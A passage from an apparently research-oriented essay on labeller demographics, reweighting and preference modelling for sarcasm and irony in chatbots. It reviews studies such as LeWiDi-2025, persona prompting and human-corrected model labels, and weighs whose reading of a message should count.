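The weighted rate matches the users' rate, whereas the unweighted rate is 0.64. When fitting a reward model, the developer multiplies each label's penalty by its weight. This changes the score gap from 0.58 in favour of the playful reply to 0.16 in favour of the plain one.

The cost is precision, because the result now depends mostly on 200 labels. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

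(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) ≈ 308

The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from 308 labels by people who matched the users. Its typical error is 2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 such labels.

That calculation treats every label as independent, but the 200 labels might come from four people. Suppose three of them choose the playful reply 40% of the time, like the rest of group B, and the fourth chooses it 80% of the time. The fourth person supplied 5% of the labels but has 20% of the weight. The weighted rate rises from 46% to 54%, so the model again ranks the replies in the wrong order. Without weights, the same person would have moved the result by only two percentage points.

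Reweighting can therefore increase the typical error when the groups differ only slightly. With 1,000 independent labels, it reduces that error only if the groups' preference rates differ by more than about 4 points. If the labels come from 16 people in group A and four in group B, and individual rates vary as much as they did among the *Yor-Sarc* labellers, the difference has to exceed about 6 points. The earlier estimate for age was 5 to 6 points, and only for sincere messages. Adding labellers from group B would lower the threshold much more than collecting more labels from the same four people.

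Real datasets can be worse. In *PERSEID*, Basile, Casola and colleagues (2024) proposed a test of irony detection based on the Italian part of MultiPICo. They noted that only one of its 24 labellers belonged to Generation X and none was older. If 40% of a product's users were 42 or over, that one person would need 40% of the weight. The 24 labellers would then provide about as much information as six equally weighted ones, and nobody could tell whether the older labeller was typical of that age group.

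### What background adds to a person's own labels

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested the objection on judgements of toxic comments. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what an individual does from their group's average. The researchers trained a model to predict the labels of 5,002 people in the United States, with a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by people of the same age, gender, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also assigned people to groups at random.

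The model's average F-score (out of 100) for labellers aged 18 to 24 was 59.4 without groups, 60.4 with the real age groups and 60.5 with random ones. Real and random groups did not differ significantly for any trait. However, the model had already learned from about 20 labels by each person, so the experiment shows only that background adds little to those labels.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Llama 3 to predict 2,614 people's ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, using the same kind of output component as a reward model. Adding each labeller's age, gender, race and education to the input improved its predictions a little. An arbitrary identification number for each labeller improved them much more, because the model could then learn that person's habits. For people whose labels the model had never seen, the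 four traits made almost no difference.

The small improvement from traits came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data. If the data contain only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her, so the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Hispanic women or people in their forties.

These two studies are strong evidence against predicting individuals' ratings from broad traits, but weaker evidence about sarcasm, because all the labellers were in the United States and neither study tested first language. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig et al., 2023) reached a more favourable conclusion. Its model predicted individual ratings 22% better than the baseline, and both demographics and opinions about online content were useful. Questions about people's online experiences reduced the need for demographic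 ones. For sarcasm, a company might learn more by asking whether labellers use winking emoji than by asking their age.

### Predicting individual readings of sarcasm and irony

The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, tested how well systems could predict individual labellers' answers in the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus and MultiPICo, an irony dataset. The sarcasm score is the average distance between the predicted and actual rating, as a share of the scale's range. The irony score is the share of wrong predictions. Both scores measure error, so lower is better.

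| System | Main information about the labeller | Sarcasm | Irony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | Past labels, plus demographics | 15.6% | 28.9% |
| DeMeVa | Ten past labels | 17.2% | 30.0% |
| McMaster | Demographics | 21.3% | 31.1% |
| Most frequent answer | None | 23.9% | 31.6% |
| Random answer | None | 35.2% | 49.9% |

The two best systems showed a language model examples of the labeller's earlier answers. When Opt-ICL's developers tested the parts of their system separately, these examples produced large gains and demographics had a negligible effect.

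Opt-ICL's score was 35% lower than that of always predicting the most frequent answer for sarcasm, but only 9% lower for irony. The type of answer explains this difference better than the number of labellers, which the organisers suggest made MultiPICo, the irony corpus, difficult. The sarcasm corpus had more labellers, with fewer labels from each. Some people rarely go above 3 on the six-point sarcasm scale, and a system can learn this from a few examples, whereas a yes-or-no irony label gives less information about someone's habits.

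The McMaster system is the best evidence for using labellers' demographics. *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025* (Sanghani, Azadi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model without information about labellers scored 22.5% on sarcasm and 31.8% on irony, slightly worse than the system that used demographics. Using nationality alone lowered the irony score to 30.7%, while using country of residence alone raised it to 32.9%.

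Even these small gains may not come from labellers' backgrounds. The model without demographics appears to have used a smaller version of RoBERTa than the model with them. Nationality also helps to identify which of MultiPICo's nine languages a text is in, and the share of "ironic" labels ranged from 27% in Dutch to 38% in Portuguese. Every labeller in the test had also appeared in the training data, so an unusual profile could have let the model recognise an individual labeller.

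### Asking a language model to answer as a group

Persona prompting means telling a language model to answer as a particular kind of person. If it worked, it would be a cheap way to add missing groups. Casola and colleagues tried it on MultiPICo with PolyLM, a multilingual model. They compared a plain prompt with two others. One named a trait, such as being Indian, and the other instead gave six example labels typical of the group. They scored the answers against the group's majority labels.

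In English, naming a nationality in the prompt raised the F-score for irony by about 0.02 for Indian, Irish and American labellers, but lowered it slightly for British and Australian ones. Adding examples to the prompt reduced the score for Australian labellers from 0.459 to 0.293. In German, both additions usually did better than the plain prompt. In French, the model almost never labelled a reply ironic unless the prompt included examples, and in Arabic examples did not help.

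Even the better scores are low. If 30% of a group's labels are "ironic", a program that labelled every reply ironic would have an F-score of 0.46. Only one of the 15 scores for English-speaking nationalities was higher, and it came from the plain prompt. Some of the improvement in German could have come from the model labelling more replies "ironic".

Models newer than PolyLM have not solved the problem. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus. The model matched individual labels 70.5% of the time with a plain prompt, 70.8% with ten examples and 68.3% with a persona. In the same paper's test of offensiveness ratings, Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the group averages by 48 percentage points with personas and by 5 points with examples.

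Studies of other subjective judgements report similar results. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun et al., 2025) found that demographic prompts did not consistently help models judge language as a particular group would, and sometimes made them worse at it. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that adding more demographic attributes can reduce agreement with people.

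In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), Ruiz, Peng and colleagues instead asked a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, to consider diverse interpretations and guess each labeller's answer over repeated attempts. Reasoning about how people might differ did not make up for not seeing their labels. The model's most common guess was wrong about irony 41.4% of the time, far more often than a program that always gave the most frequent answer.

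### Correcting model labels with human ones

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations* proposes using a model's labels only as a first estimate. The model labels every text, people from each group label a small sample, and the difference between them corrects the estimate. In its simplest form,

group's rate = model's average + average of (human label − model label) on the sample

If a model labels 40% of replies sarcastic, but a group's members label the sampled replies sarcastic 10 percentage points less often than the model does, the corrected estimate for the group is 30%. The method uses an initial random sample to find the groups whose labels the model most often gets wrong, then collects more labels from those groups. It adjusts the weights so that the extra labels do not distort the result.

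The corrected estimate of the average offensiveness rating by people aged 50 and over was off by 5.2 points, compared with 24 to 28 for GPT-5.2 alone, depending on the prompt. Most of the improvement came from having human labels at all, since a random sample of the same number of labels was off by only 5.6 points.

For irony, the paper found no reliable difference between groups in how often gpt-oss-120b was wrong. Choosing groups by their error rate would so have been no better than choosing at random, and the researchers did not run the method on MultiPICo. Two of the 12 comparisons, one for age and one for nationality, had p-values below 0.05 before correction for multiple tests. A sample of 1,000 labels could have been too small to detect modest differences.

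The researchers tested the model on the sarcasm corpus, using 200 human labels. With example prompts, the model's labels differed from 38% of those from Black evaluators and 23% to 30% of those from other ethnic groups, though the difference between groups was not significant (p = 0.16).

| Ethnicity | Model alone, with examples | With randomly chosen human labels | With targeted human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
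| White | 12.8 points | 2.6 points | 3.1 points |
| Black | 20.2 points | 8.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Asian | 19.9 points | 8.8 points | 12.4 points |
| Mixed | 15.7 points | 14.3 points | 14.3 points |

Targeting reduced the average error slightly for Black evaluators but increased it for Asian and White evaluators. Random sampling had the smaller error for every age group and for both genders. A company worried about age would therefore do better to collect ordinary human labels than to build a targeting system.

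The method also estimates only how often a group calls texts sarcastic, not which texts the group reads differently, so it cannot correct a preference label on a particular pair of replies. The paper suggests extending it to preference training but does not test this.

### Options that do not rely on demographics

Other remedies deal with the misunderstanding itself, or with what the system does about it.

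| Option | Premise it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Show labellers more context | 1: groups read sarcasm differently | Longer tasks and less privacy for users |
| Ask authors what they meant | 1, by replacing the labeller's guess | An extra question for each message |
| Keep the distribution of labels | 3: aggregation preserves or hides the difference | Several labels for each pair |
| Learn individual preferences | 3 and 4: one score serves users who differ from labellers | A stored history for each user |
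| Train the assistant to ask | 2: the reading decides the reply | An extra turn in the conversation |

Context helped Oprea and Magdy's labellers with another first language catch more sarcasm, but it did not make them less likely to see sarcasm where there was none. Asking a message's author whether it was sarcastic would be more useful, since every labeller would then know the intended meaning and only differences in taste would remain. Authors sometimes mislabel their own messages, and a company cannot easily question people who wrote years ago. But it could add the question with little effort wherever labellers write their own prompts.

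Keeping the distribution means training a model to predict the share of people who will hear sarcasm, say 60%, instead of only the majority's answer. In the competition, the best system's predictions of the share of "ironic" labels were wrong by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 points for using the same typical distribution for every text. Much of the remaining error probably came from the labels, since MultiPICo has only about five per text. If 30% of people would call a reply ironic, the share among five randomly chosen people differs from 30% by 17 points on average. PromotionGo, a system that used no information about labellers, statistically tied for first place on this task, so a company may not need to collect demographics to find out which messages divide people.

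For sarcasm, the evidence is strongest for learning individual preferences. DeMeVa beat the demographic system on both tasks with only ten past labels per person. But those labels recorded how people read others' sarcasm, whereas a chatbot needs data on how its user writes and which replies they like. It would have none when a new user sends a first message.

An assistant that asks what the user meant does not need to know anyone's background. Suppose acting on the wrong reading causes the user 1 unit of inconvenience and answering a question causes 0.2. If p is the chance that the message is sarcastic, acting on the likelier reading causes an expected inconvenience of p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, so the assistant should ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. It would ask about "Nice, the menu has moved again" if p were 0.6, but not about the message on the deleted files if p were 0.97.

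No one appears to have published a test of a chatbot trained this way for sarcasm. Ordinary preference labels might discourage clarifying questions, since HH-RLHF's labellers favoured direct advice over them. A developer would probably have to reward these questions separately and limit how often the chatbot asks them, because users will soon stop joking if they have to explain every joke.

### Whose reading should count

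Reweighting is meant to match the average user's judgement, while learning individual preferences is meant to match a particular user's. Asking authors is meant to establish what they meant.

Supporters of perspectivism, the approach behind MultiPICo, object to reducing labels to one correct answer. Basile and colleagues describe perspectivist research as treating all the labellers' voices as valid. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations* argues that reasonable people disagree about whether language is polite or toxic, and that a majority label discards information about how they perceive it. Perspectivists aim to represent each group's judgements accurately, even if no group is right.

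That argument is convincing for politeness, but less so for a user's own sarcasm. Someone who writes "Well done, you have been on this since morning" as a Nigerian greeting does not mean it as a complaint, even if 90% of users would read it as one. Weighting the labels to match those users would make the chatbot more confident in the wrong reading. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus includes ratings by the people who wrote the replies, but both the 2026 paper and the competition used the observers' ratings as the target.

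Knowing the author's intention is not always enough. It does not show whether the user would enjoy a joke in return, and authors may disagree about what counts as sarcasm. If a user asks for a sarcastic birthday card, the recipient's reading also matters, because a joke that only its author recognises may hurt the recipient. For a card that many people will read, the spread of readings is more useful than one person's intention.

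Targeting the average user is practical for a product that gives everyone the same reply, and it prevents a small group of labellers from deciding for everyone. But in the reweighted example, the 46% of users who prefer the playful reply would still get the plain one. Targeting the particular user would avoid that, but it would require collecting personal data. Using someone's age or country in place of that data would bring back the original objection. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations* warns against treating a finding about people over 50 as a claim about any particular older person.

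Much of the dispute disappears when users write the messages themselves, because the author and the user are the same person. A chatbot can try to work out what that person meant and then choose a reply that suits their taste, or the average user's taste if it knows nothing about them. But when a manager pastes in a colleague's message about staying late, the author and the user are different people. The chatbot should then judge whether the colleague minds staying late by what she meant, and use the manager's preferences only to decide how to word its answer.
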